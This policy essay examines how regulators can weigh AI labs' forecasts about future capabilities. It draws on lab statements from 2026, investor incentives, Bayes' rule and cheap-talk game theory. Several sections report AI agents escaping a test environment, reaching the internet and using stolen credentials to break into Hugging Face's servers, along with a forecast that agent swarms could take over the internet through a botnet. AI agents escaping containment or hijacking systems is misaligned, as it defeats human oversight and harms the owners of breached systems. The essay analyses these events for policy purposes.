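# How regulators should weigh AI capability forecasts from labs that withhold their reasoning

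## What do AI labs say is coming, and what do they keep back?

AI labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Their leaders regularly tell governments and the public what AI will be able to do within months or a few years. Unlike reports of what a model can do today, these capability forecasts can't be tested yet. Regulators have to take some view of them, because much of the AI law now under discussion is justified only if very powerful systems are close. However, the labs hold most of the evidence and largely do not publish it.

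### A warning with a date on it

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, based partly on a forecast about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that "in 6–12 months", or between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

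Amodei's forecast concerns a swarm that is more capable than one that had already escaped a lab's control that summer and similarly misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. He wrote that such a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, but he did not predict one or give a probability. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) omits the conditions from its headline and shortens the window to half a year in its opening paragraph. A regulator who learns of the forecast from such coverage will see a stronger claim than Amodei made.

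Part of Amodei's basis is public. According to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the incident. Amodei's other reason is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer because it now helps to build the next generation of AI, an early form of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders have less evidence about this and depend mainly on the labs' own accounts, such as the June 2026 Anthropic report that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* singles out.

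The forecast's weak point is the step from one break-in to the whole internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, put the forecast to security professionals and noted that Amodei had given few specifics. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify answered that the internet runs on too many separate networks for a single takeover, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training body, said an ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses its victims' machines, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power that somebody must supply and can cut off. The Hugging Face agents had also been running in a hacking test, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous behaviour switched off.

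Others Sabin interviewed took the danger seriously but made a smaller claim. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Damage on that scale may be enough to justify a good deal of preparation by regulators, even if nobody ever controls "the entire internet".

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised a separate objection about misalignment, telling ABC News that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the test environment's security was "extremely lax". Lax security explains how the agents got out, but it is much less informative about what more capable agents could do once outside, which is what Amodei was forecasting.

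### Statements from other labs

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning on 22 November 2026, shortly after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis worked out with the company's model, Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, summarised it as saying that superintelligence is arriving soon and that people's response over the next year will matter greatly, but the words she quotes from Wang contain no date. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in virtually every field, but Wang wrote of systems "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", a much higher bar. He also rejected the idea that such systems are inevitable, so the warning is partly about what people choose to do.

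Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast of 6 December 2026 that the world is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity, a supposed moment when AI progress outruns human control and understanding, has no agreed threshold or date. Altman would not make a confident prediction even about 2029. He was more concrete about OpenAI's coming models, which he expects to invent things that people could not have, if they get enough computing power and some source of feedback. The examples ranged from video games and chips to space elevators. A few days earlier, he had called the next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). Outsiders can test at least some of that once the models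 are released.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gives the clearest timetable, though for a less demanding milestone: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), traces how his estimate changed during 2026. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three. The October estimate puts the earliest date about eight months sooner than the June estimate did, and the latest about twenty months sooner. The article cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis also runs, as one reason for the change, but better drug design is weak evidence for when machines will match the whole of human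 cognition.

Even the definition changes when other people report it. In *'It's Soon'*, Kanchwala reports Hassabis as describing human-level cognition across "a broad range of abilities", which a system could reach well before it had every human ability. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts as saying that superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. "As soon as" refers to the early end of a range, and a reader who takes it for the middle will be too alarmed.

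So Amodei, Wang, Altman and Hassabis are forecasting different things, and a regulator cannot simply average their dates.

### Reports, forecasts and warnings of harm

Regulators can sort labs' claims into three kinds: reports of what a model does now, forecasts of what AI will be able to do by a certain time, and warnings that AI may cause harm. A capability leads to harm only if somebody misuses it or loses control of it and the defences fail.

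Lab leaders often mix reports, forecasts and warnings. In another essay Amodei wrote that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had revealed real risks to cybersecurity, that the financial sector and critical infrastructure could face disruption, and that biological risks "may soon follow". The statement about the model's hacking ability is a report, which anyone with access to the model can check. The statement about disruption is a warning. The statement about biological risks is both a forecast and a warning, since it assumes that models will gain dangerous biological skills and that people or the models themselves will use those skills.

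Some kinds of claim are also easier to test than others. A forecast with a date can be checked when the date arrives, but a warning may never get a fair test. If governments act on it and nothing happens, it is hard to tell whether the action worked or the danger was never there. In the botnet statement, the July break-in is a report, the growth in a swarm's abilities by September 2027 is a forecast, and the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars is a warning. A regulator can accept the report in full, give the forecast moderate odds and still doubt the warning.

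### What the labs withhold, and why

Most importantly, outsiders lack access to the models that labs use internally but have not released. In August 2026, *OpenAI 的中场战事*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), described the leading companies as having started to hide things. Drawing on a report in *TIME*, it listed what OpenAI had shown a visiting journalist of its then-unreleased Astra: sixteen agents working together on research-level mathematics, and automated research that could do a week of a junior AI researcher's work. The public learned of these abilities through a demonstration that the company arranged.

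Labs also keep back their training methods. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Labs keep most test results on internal models private too, including measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research, which bear directly on forecasts of recursive self-improvement. When a lab does publish a risk assessment, it may remove passages first. For example, the August 2026 risk report linked in Amodei's essay is redacted.

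Labs give several reasons for withholding information. Training methods are trade secrets that competitors could copy. Details of a lab's defences would help anyone trying to steal a model. Some findings are dangerous in themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and their statement did not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. Altman gave a different kind of reason in the podcast, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). He said the government has reasonably decided that it should determine who sees what about cryptography, and when.

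These are good reasons for withholding an attack technique or a training recipe, but much weaker ones for withholding the reasoning behind a forecast's date. Amodei could have put a percentage on the botnet forecast, or named a test result that would make him withdraw it, without helping an attacker or a rival.

### What hangs on the answer

Governments are already making decisions that depend on these claims. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that the Trump administration is setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". Three kinds of measures are under discussion, and they rely on different claims.

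A duty to test models before release can rest largely on reports about current models, since models that hack well already exist. Waiting periods between one generation of models and the next depend more on forecasts. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes Anthropic's self-imposed rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A legal version would be justified only if AI is about to speed up its own development. Emergency preparation depends on warnings of harm. One such measure is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that Giella says would make developers maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems.

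Regulators can also do harm by acting on a false forecast. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that rushing to legislate before people understand the technology almost inevitably produces wrong rules, which are worse than no rules.

Many people discount the labs' claims. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that company leaders are selected for optimism about AI and have funds to raise and their own work to promote. Others defer to insiders. After Wang's post, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, asked how many more of the labs' engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Still others want proof. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel complained to Sabin that anyone can invent science-fiction plots without having to "show your predicates or the rest of your work".

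80,000 Hours partly accepts the lab leaders' forecasts. Its reviewer grants that the leaders have the best view of coming systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic, and guesses that events will come perhaps a few years later than they predict.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Each of these reactions contains a judgement about how much a statement should change the listener's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes that judgement explicit. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 9:

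posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a regulator gives a forecast a prior of 10 per cent, and thinks a lab would issue it 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. Put as counts, 100 of 1,000 such forecasts are true, and the lab issues 60 of those and 180 of the 900 false ones. So 60 of the 240 forecasts she hears are true.

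With the same ratio, a prior of 1 per cent rises only to about 3 per cent, and one of 50 per cent rises to 75. Two regulators can therefore agree about a lab's reliability and still disagree about the forecast. One possible prior for AGI comes from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. 80,000 Hours notes that in February 2026 they gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033. But these forecasters have also heard the labs' claims, so a regulator who starts from their figures and then updates on those claims counts some of the evidence twice.

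A sincere forecast can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a lab leader would be equally worried whether or not the danger was near, a listener can't use that worry to judge how near it is.

Economists who study such exchanges call the lab the speaker and the regulator the listener. The speaker's private information is what the speaker knows and the listener cannot observe. This information may still be wrong. For example, according to ifanr, OpenAI admitted that before the July incident it had a tool for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not switched it on, because it underestimated what the models could do.

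Private information also determines how large the ratio can reasonably be for a regulator who has already studied the public record. If Amodei based his botnet forecast only on the Hugging Face incident, it would add little beyond his interpretation of an investigation she could read and judge for herself. If he also drew on results from models that nobody outside Anthropic has seen, the forecast may deserve a ratio well above 1.

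## Which way do a lab's interests push its claims?

The likelihood ratio depends on how often a lab would issue a forecast if it were false, and that depends partly on who will read it. When a chief executive publishes an essay about superintelligence, investors, customers, job applicants, rival labs, officials and the public can all read it, and each group can reward the lab or make trouble for it. These incentives may create a bias, meaning a gap between the belief the lab wants people to hold and the belief its own information supports. The bias can run in either direction, and it can differ between a forecast that very capable AI is close and a warning that AI may do great harm, because the same audience may welcome one and dislike the other.

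| Audience | Likely response to "very capable AI is close" | Likely response to "AI may do great harm" |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Pay more for the lab's shares | Worry about lawsuits, bans and lost sales |
| Customers | Commit to the lab's products | Delay buying or demand stronger contracts |
| Recruits | Join in order to take part | Join to work on safety, or stay away |
| Rival labs | Speed up | Speed up, or agree to slow down together |
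| Regulators | Prepare rules, or clear the way for a national lead | Impose rules that burden competitors, the speaker or both |
| The public | Hope for cures, or fear for jobs | Oppose new models |

### Investors, customers and recruits

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Its market value briefly passed $2 trillion that day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI has filed confidentially but has not yet gone public, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gives its value as $852 billion. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner,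 its CFO says*).

Anthropic's pitch to investors includes a capability forecast. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was preparing to tell them that its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would earn if it captured every possible sale, exceeds $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* that Anthropic reportedly started from all the work AI models could do, rather than from what businesses now spend on software. The total is nearly the size of the US economy and about a quarter of world output, so it assumes, without giving a date, that AI can take over much of what people are paid to do.

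The company reportedly aims for sales of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, less than 1 per cent of that $30 trillion market. Alex Brunicki of Backed VC told Nolan that professional investors will build their own cash-flow models and treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement, while small investors may take it literally. Regulators should treat the figure as the professionals do.

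The labs also need money. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, notes that the AI giants' revenue is not keeping pace with their spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 49 times its revenue for the first half of 2026. An S-1 is the registration document that a company files in the US before it first sells shares to the public. Those commitments would be hard to justify unless much better models arrive and people pay for them. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Smaller companies raise money on the same prospect. The Information lists $650 million for Recursive Superintelligence, $300 million for Ricursive and $50 million for Inherent.

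Labs make a similar pitch to customers. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants to move Claude towards millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. Recruits hear the pitch too, because a lab that pays people partly in shares has to persuade them that the shares will be worth much more later. Anthropic's staff hold shares, and they could sell 10 per cent of them on the first day of trading, according to *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026).

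### Regulatory capture and marketing by fear

On the same day in early December, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on AI. Amodei's plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and government power to block training or releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion, that the labs want to cement their position and block new competitors.

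Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, made a more detailed case against Amodei's September proposals in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would require the whole industry to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He still thinks Amodei believes what he is saying.

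The labs reply that they are asking for rules that bind themselves, and that in some cases they are moving first. In September, without waiting for its rivals, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) describes the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, "even at a cost". But Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will adopt only the evaluators on its own, and will slow down only if the whole industry does.

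Each of Amodei's rules would hurt different companies. Compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little and less prepared competitors more, so Sacks's charge fits it well. The waiting period would fall hardest on labs that rely most on their own models to build new ones, and Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic. Capture does not explain the power to block models well. The government that would hold this power ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is still fighting the designation in court. A firm that only wanted protection from competitors would hardly ask that government for a veto over its products.

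Other critics accuse the labs of marketing by fear, since a frightening description of a product also makes it sound impressive. The accusation fits some claims better than others. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software is probably also good at writing software, so a lab that reports dangerous hacking skills is advertising something customers want. But a warning that the lab may lose control of its agents is unlikely to persuade a business to let those agents manage its accounts.

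Proving that a lab has a selfish motive would not settle whether the danger is real. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue for a camp of people who believe both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

### Reasons to understate

Labs also have reasons to say too little. If a lab believed it was months ahead, announcing this would alert its rivals and might spur them to move faster. It might also prompt the government to intervene. Nolan notes that Anthropic's filing lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks, and a credible claim to have built a self-improving system would presumably make that more likely.

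Warnings have been unpopular in Washington. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". When an interviewer asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about executives who want regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The public can object too, as when protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

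Investors, customers and recruits mostly reward a lab for saying that powerful AI is close, while the rewards for saying that it is dangerous are mixed. Admitting failures in its own safety work helps a lab little, except with people who value candour. Regulators therefore have more reason to discount a lab's forecast dates than its admissions. They also can't correct for bias by discounting every lab's claims equally, because a lab that is far ahead may be the one saying least. How much a known bias weakens a claim depends on the size of the bias, and the next section gives the formal relationship.

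### The interests of those who dismiss the warnings

Regulators should also ask whether people who dismiss AI risk would say the same thing if the danger were real. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that worries about AI are "made up". Nvidia sells the chips on which labs train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. That gives Huang a commercial reason to deny that powerful AI is dangerous, though not to doubt that it is coming soon. He also probably knows more about chip orders than about what the labs' internal models can do. Regulators should therefore give his dismissal very little weight.

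Officials who favour fast development have political interests. Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax and rejected new federal rules. Bessent complained of "alarmism without solutions" and said the US cannot lose its lead to China. But his actions suggest that he takes some of the danger seriously. He discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in September, and the US plans to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. Such preparations are better evidence of what a government believes than its remarks about the industry.

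Martindale reports that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are far less keen on outside regulation than the closed labs are. They have a strong commercial reason, because they can't recall a model once people have copied it, so rules that make developers responsible for later misuse would burden them most. The closed labs have the opposite interest. Brunicki told Nolan that Anthropic could struggle to win a large share of its market as companies adopt specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems, and strict rules on open-weight models would reduce that competition.

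Chinese authorities have also dismissed the labs' concerns as fearmongering. Bessent puts Chinese models at "80%, 90%" of the power of American ones, so the authorities may expect a joint slowdown to keep China in second place.

### Shading a claim without lying

A lab can mislead people without stating anything false, for example by using a term loosely. Fortune defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems that autonomously design, build and train their own successors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the same term for something much weaker, AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic says it already sees signs of. A reader of both may conclude that the stronger process has begun. Anthropic's figures for code have a similar weakness. Its engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, but the amount of code is weak evidence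 of whether Claude can choose the right experiments.

A lab can also leave out the date. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a timeline of the company's work ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", in which agents might build and train models themselves, and its date is "20XX?". This may be an honest admission of ignorance. But in May the company's co-founder Jack Clark gave Axios a forecast that anyone can score in January 2029, a chance of at least 60 per cent that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

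Timing can also add to a claim's effect. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Three days later, Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, published a warning about self-improving AI and called for an industry-wide pause, and Fortune remarked on the timing. The coincidence is weak evidence of a plan, because the company was preparing its share sale from June to November and anything it published in those months would have looked well timed. Amodei's September essay has a more obvious trigger, since it appeared four days after he responded to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned while accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives".

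Omission is harder to detect, but regulators can look for it by comparing what a lab tells different audiences. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", an unusual statement for a share offering. Mowshowitz still thinks the company played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal business. Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. But not every gap is deliberate. Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results from the S-1, and Mowshowitz replied that it could not have prepared full statements in the 26 days available.

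### Sincere overconfidence and self-selection

People can also mislead others because they have misled themselves. A lab leader who honestly believes that superintelligence is two years away, when the evidence supports five, leaves listeners with the same error as one who exaggerates on purpose. The threat of a fine may deter the exaggerator, but not the sincere believer, who doesn't expect to be fined. Karpf's view of Amodei mixes the two. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it gives way to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

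Self-selection biases a lab's views even if everyone there reasons carefully. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to want to work at a lab, as 80,000 Hours observed of company leaders. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 qualified researchers expect superintelligence soon. If half of them join a lab and a tenth of the other 700 do, about 68 per cent of the lab's staff (150 of 220) expect superintelligence soon, compared with 30 per cent of the profession, before any of the staff has seen an internal model.

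A regulator who hears that most of a lab's researchers expect superintelligence soon needs to know what they expected before they joined. A lab could easily find out by asking new staff for a forecast on their first day and again a year later. If their confidence rose, the reason might only be that they had spent a year among colleagues who already held that view. The survey would be more useful if it also compared staff who work with the lab's internal models with staff who do not.

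## How much can a claim without evidence tell a regulator?

A lab's forecast can be informative even when everyone knows the lab cares how people respond to it. How informative it is depends on the size of the lab's bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out this relationship for what economists now call cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, can't be checked and binds nobody. Many capability forecasts come close to this. When a chief executive writes that a capability is a year away and shows no evidence, the regulator can neither verify the claim nor hold the lab to it.

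### Why exact claims fail and broad ones survive

Suppose the nearness of some capability is a number from 0 (far off) to 1 (imminent), and only the lab knows it. Before the lab speaks, the regulator thinks every value is equally likely, so her best estimate is 0.5. The lab can make any claim it likes, and she then revises her estimate and acts on it. She wants the estimate to match the truth, while the lab wants it to exceed the truth by a bias, b, which both sides know. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between her estimate and the one that side wants. The lab wants only a moderate overestimate. If the true number is 0.40 and b is 0.05, it wants her to believe 0.45, not 0.90.

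If the regulator took stated numbers at face value, a lab whose true figure is 0.40 would say 0.45. If she learned to subtract 0.05, it would say 0.50, and if she then subtracted 0.10, it would say 0.55. Whatever correction she applies, the lab gains by adding a little more, so she can't believe any exact claim.

With broad categories, a lab can't exaggerate slightly. Suppose the regulator recognises only three messages, "far off", "some way off" and "imminent", and answers them with estimates of 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A lab whose own estimate is 0.40 wants her to believe 0.45. "Some way off" would leave her estimate 0.15 below that and "imminent" would leave it 0.28 above, so the lab chooses the accurate category out of self-interest.

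The boundaries have to fall where a lab is indifferent between two neighbouring messages. The regulator's estimate for each category is its midpoint, so if three successive boundaries are x₀, x₁ and x₂, a lab exactly at x₁ is indifferent when

x₂ − x₁ = (x₁ − x₀) + 4b

Each category must therefore be 4b wider than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. With b = 0.05, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so w is about 0.13 and the cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth category would not fit, because the extra widths alone would total 1.2.

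| Bias | Categories | Cut points | Regulator's estimate after each message | Fall in her variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.50 | 0% |

The variance, or average squared error of the regulator's estimate, is 1/12 before the lab makes its claim. At a bias of 0.25, a second category would have to be at least as wide as the whole scale, so there is only one category and the lab's claim gives the regulator no information.

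Suppose 0 means a capability is twenty years away and 1 means it is available now, so a bias of 0.05 is one year. A lab that wants the regulator to expect the capability one year too early can credibly tell her only whether it is more than about 17 years away, between 11 and 17, or less than 11. With a bias of four years, the lab can credibly tell her only whether the capability is more or less than 18 years away, and with five years it can't credibly tell her anything about the timing.

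How much the lab's words can tell a regulator depends on the size of the lab's bias relative to her remaining uncertainty. If she is already sure that the capability will come within five years, a bias of fifteen months is enough to make the lab's words uninformative. So cheap talk helps least in the debate regulators are now having, about whether something will take one year or three. Besides narrowing her uncertainty, a regulator's own research can weaken the lab's messages in another way. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) adds an independent signal for the listener to the model and finds that it may make the speaker's messages less informative. One likely reason is that the speaker can exaggerate more safely when the listener has other evidence to pull her estimate back.

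### "Imminent" is the vaguest thing a lab can say

The categories widen towards the top because labs with different private information all want to be in the highest one. With a bias of 0.05, every lab with a true number from 0.47 to 1 sends the same message, "imminent". Suppose the regulator starts with a 10 per cent probability that the capability is in the nearest tenth of the scale, above 0.9. Every lab above 0.9 says "imminent", but so do 48 per cent of labs below 0.9. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.1, and the message raises her probability to only 19 per cent. With a bias of 0.2, the ratio is about 1.1 and her probability rises to 11 per cent.

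A lab's statement that a capability is far off is rarer and much more informative than a statement that it is imminent. With a bias of 0.2, "far off" moves the regulator's estimate from 0.50 to 0.05, while "imminent" moves it only to 0.55. A lab that wants a higher estimate has no motive to claim falsely that the capability is far off, so Wolitzky describes the speaker with the lowest number as able to "confess" credibly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for misstating the truth and finds a similar pattern, in which speakers with low numbers reveal them and those with high numbers cluster at the top of the scale.

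Under this rule, a regulator should give very little weight to Altman's remark that the world is on the eve of the singularity, and more to his refusal, on the same podcast, to predict it confidently even by 2029. But the rule assumes that the lab wants her estimate to be higher. If a lab has reasons to understate its progress, she should give little weight to a claim that something is far off and more to an admission that it is close.

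A biased lab gains nothing on average from its bias if the regulator understands it. With b = 0.2, she hears "far off" a tenth of the time and "imminent" the rest, and her estimates still average 0.50. The bias hurts the lab when it has something urgent to report, because it can't raise her estimate above 0.55 even when the true value is 0.95.

Ignoring labs altogether is also a stable arrangement. If the regulator disregards every statement, the labs have no reason to choose their words carefully, so she is right to disregard them. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling" outcome. But when the bias is small, both sides would do better with the informative outcome. At a bias of 0.05, a regulator who announces that she will never believe a lab gives up an 81 per cent reduction in variance.

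### Questions a biased lab can answer

A biased speaker has less room to exaggerate when only a few answers are possible. Wolitzky gives an example in which the truth can only be 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. If the bias is small enough, the speaker reports honestly, because even the smallest lie would land further from its target than the truth. With a bias of 3/16, a speaker who knows the truth is 0 would instead claim ¼, which misses its target by 1/16 rather than 3/16. A regulator may therefore get more honest answers about distinct stages, such as whether a model has designed a complete training run without help, than about a sliding scale of "progress".

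The model also assumes that the lab doesn't want the regulator to be wildly wrong. A lab that always wants the highest possible estimate, whatever the truth, can't tell her anything about how near a single capability is, but it may still be able to tell her which of two is nearer. In Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and wants only to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe praise of either good, but the seller gains nothing by lying about which is better. When the seller says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from a half to two-thirds, and the buyer is better off too.

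Similarly, a lab that exaggerates everything might honestly say whether dangerous skill in hacking or in biology will come first, but only if it has an equal interest in both. A lab that sells security products has a reason to name hacking, and Wolitzky doubts that such comparisons remain credible when a lab has even a small preference of this kind.

### One statement, two audiences

Labs usually make their forecasts in public, where investors and regulators may reward different claims. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses how this affects credibility. In its model, a speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each audience acts on what it comes to believe. A private claim is credible to an audience only if telling the truth gets the speaker a better response from that audience, whichever situation is true. For a public claim, the same must hold for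 the two audiences' responses added together.

Suppose a lab wants investors to think a capability is near, so that its shares rise, and wants the regulator to think it is far off, so that she writes fewer rules. The numbers below are illustrative gains to the lab from telling the truth rather than the opposite.

| | Investors alone | Regulator alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability is near | +3 | −2 | +1 |
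| The capability is far off | −2 | +3 | +1 |

Neither audience could believe the lab in private, because in one of the two situations the lab would gain by lying. Both can believe it in public, because a lie that helps the lab with one audience hurts it with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and suggest the example of a firm that wants to look rich to a bond-rater and poor to a union.

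The balance is easy to upset. If investors' reactions double, as they might around a share sale, a lab that truthfully says a capability is far off loses 4 with investors and gains only 3 with the regulator. It will then say "near" whether or not that is true, and neither audience learns anything. Having two audiences also doesn't keep a lab honest when it wants regulators to expect powerful AI soon, perhaps to get rules that burden its rivals, because saying "near" then helps it with both.

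A second audience can also spoil communication that would have worked in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A lab that would be candid with a regulator in a closed briefing may have too much at stake with shareholders to say the same in a public essay. Regulators should therefore seek both kinds of statement. A confidential answer is more credible when investors' reactions matter most to the lab, while a claim the lab will also make to investors is more credible when the lab would have a reason to mislead the regulator in private.

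An experiment by Marco Battaglini and Uliana Makarov gives the theory some support. One speaker addressed one listener and then two, or two and then one, under several sets of payoffs. Adding a listener made people more honest where the theory predicted discipline, and destroyed communication where it predicted subversion. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe the experiment in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*.

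The theory also predicts vague public statements from a speaker that many people watch. Farrell and Gibbons cite Jeremy Stein's work on the US Federal Reserve, which found that its announcements about future policy can be credible but not completely precise. A lab that says "soon" may be giving as much information as it credibly can.

### Building a reputation and spending it

Labs deal with regulators many times, which should encourage honesty. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives comes to trust the speaker after repeatedly receiving accurate and valuable information. But Sobel also describes situations in which a speaker benefits from exploiting that trust. A speaker with bad motives can be honest for years, then mislead the listener once, when the most is at stake.

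A lab's past accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it looks. Suppose a regulator thinks a lab is equally likely to be candid or opportunistic, and the lab has made five accurate reports on minor matters. If a candid lab would always be accurate and an opportunist would be accurate 80 per cent of the time, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. Together, the five reports raise the odds that the lab is candid to about 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. But if an opportunist would deliberately tell the truth on minor matters, each report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

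Concern for reputation can even lead an honest lab to withhold its most important news. Suppose it sees a result that suggests faster progress than anyone expects. Reporting the result would make the lab resemble the ones that exaggerate, and the regulator might then discount its later reports. The lab may therefore report only conservative findings until it has built up more trust.

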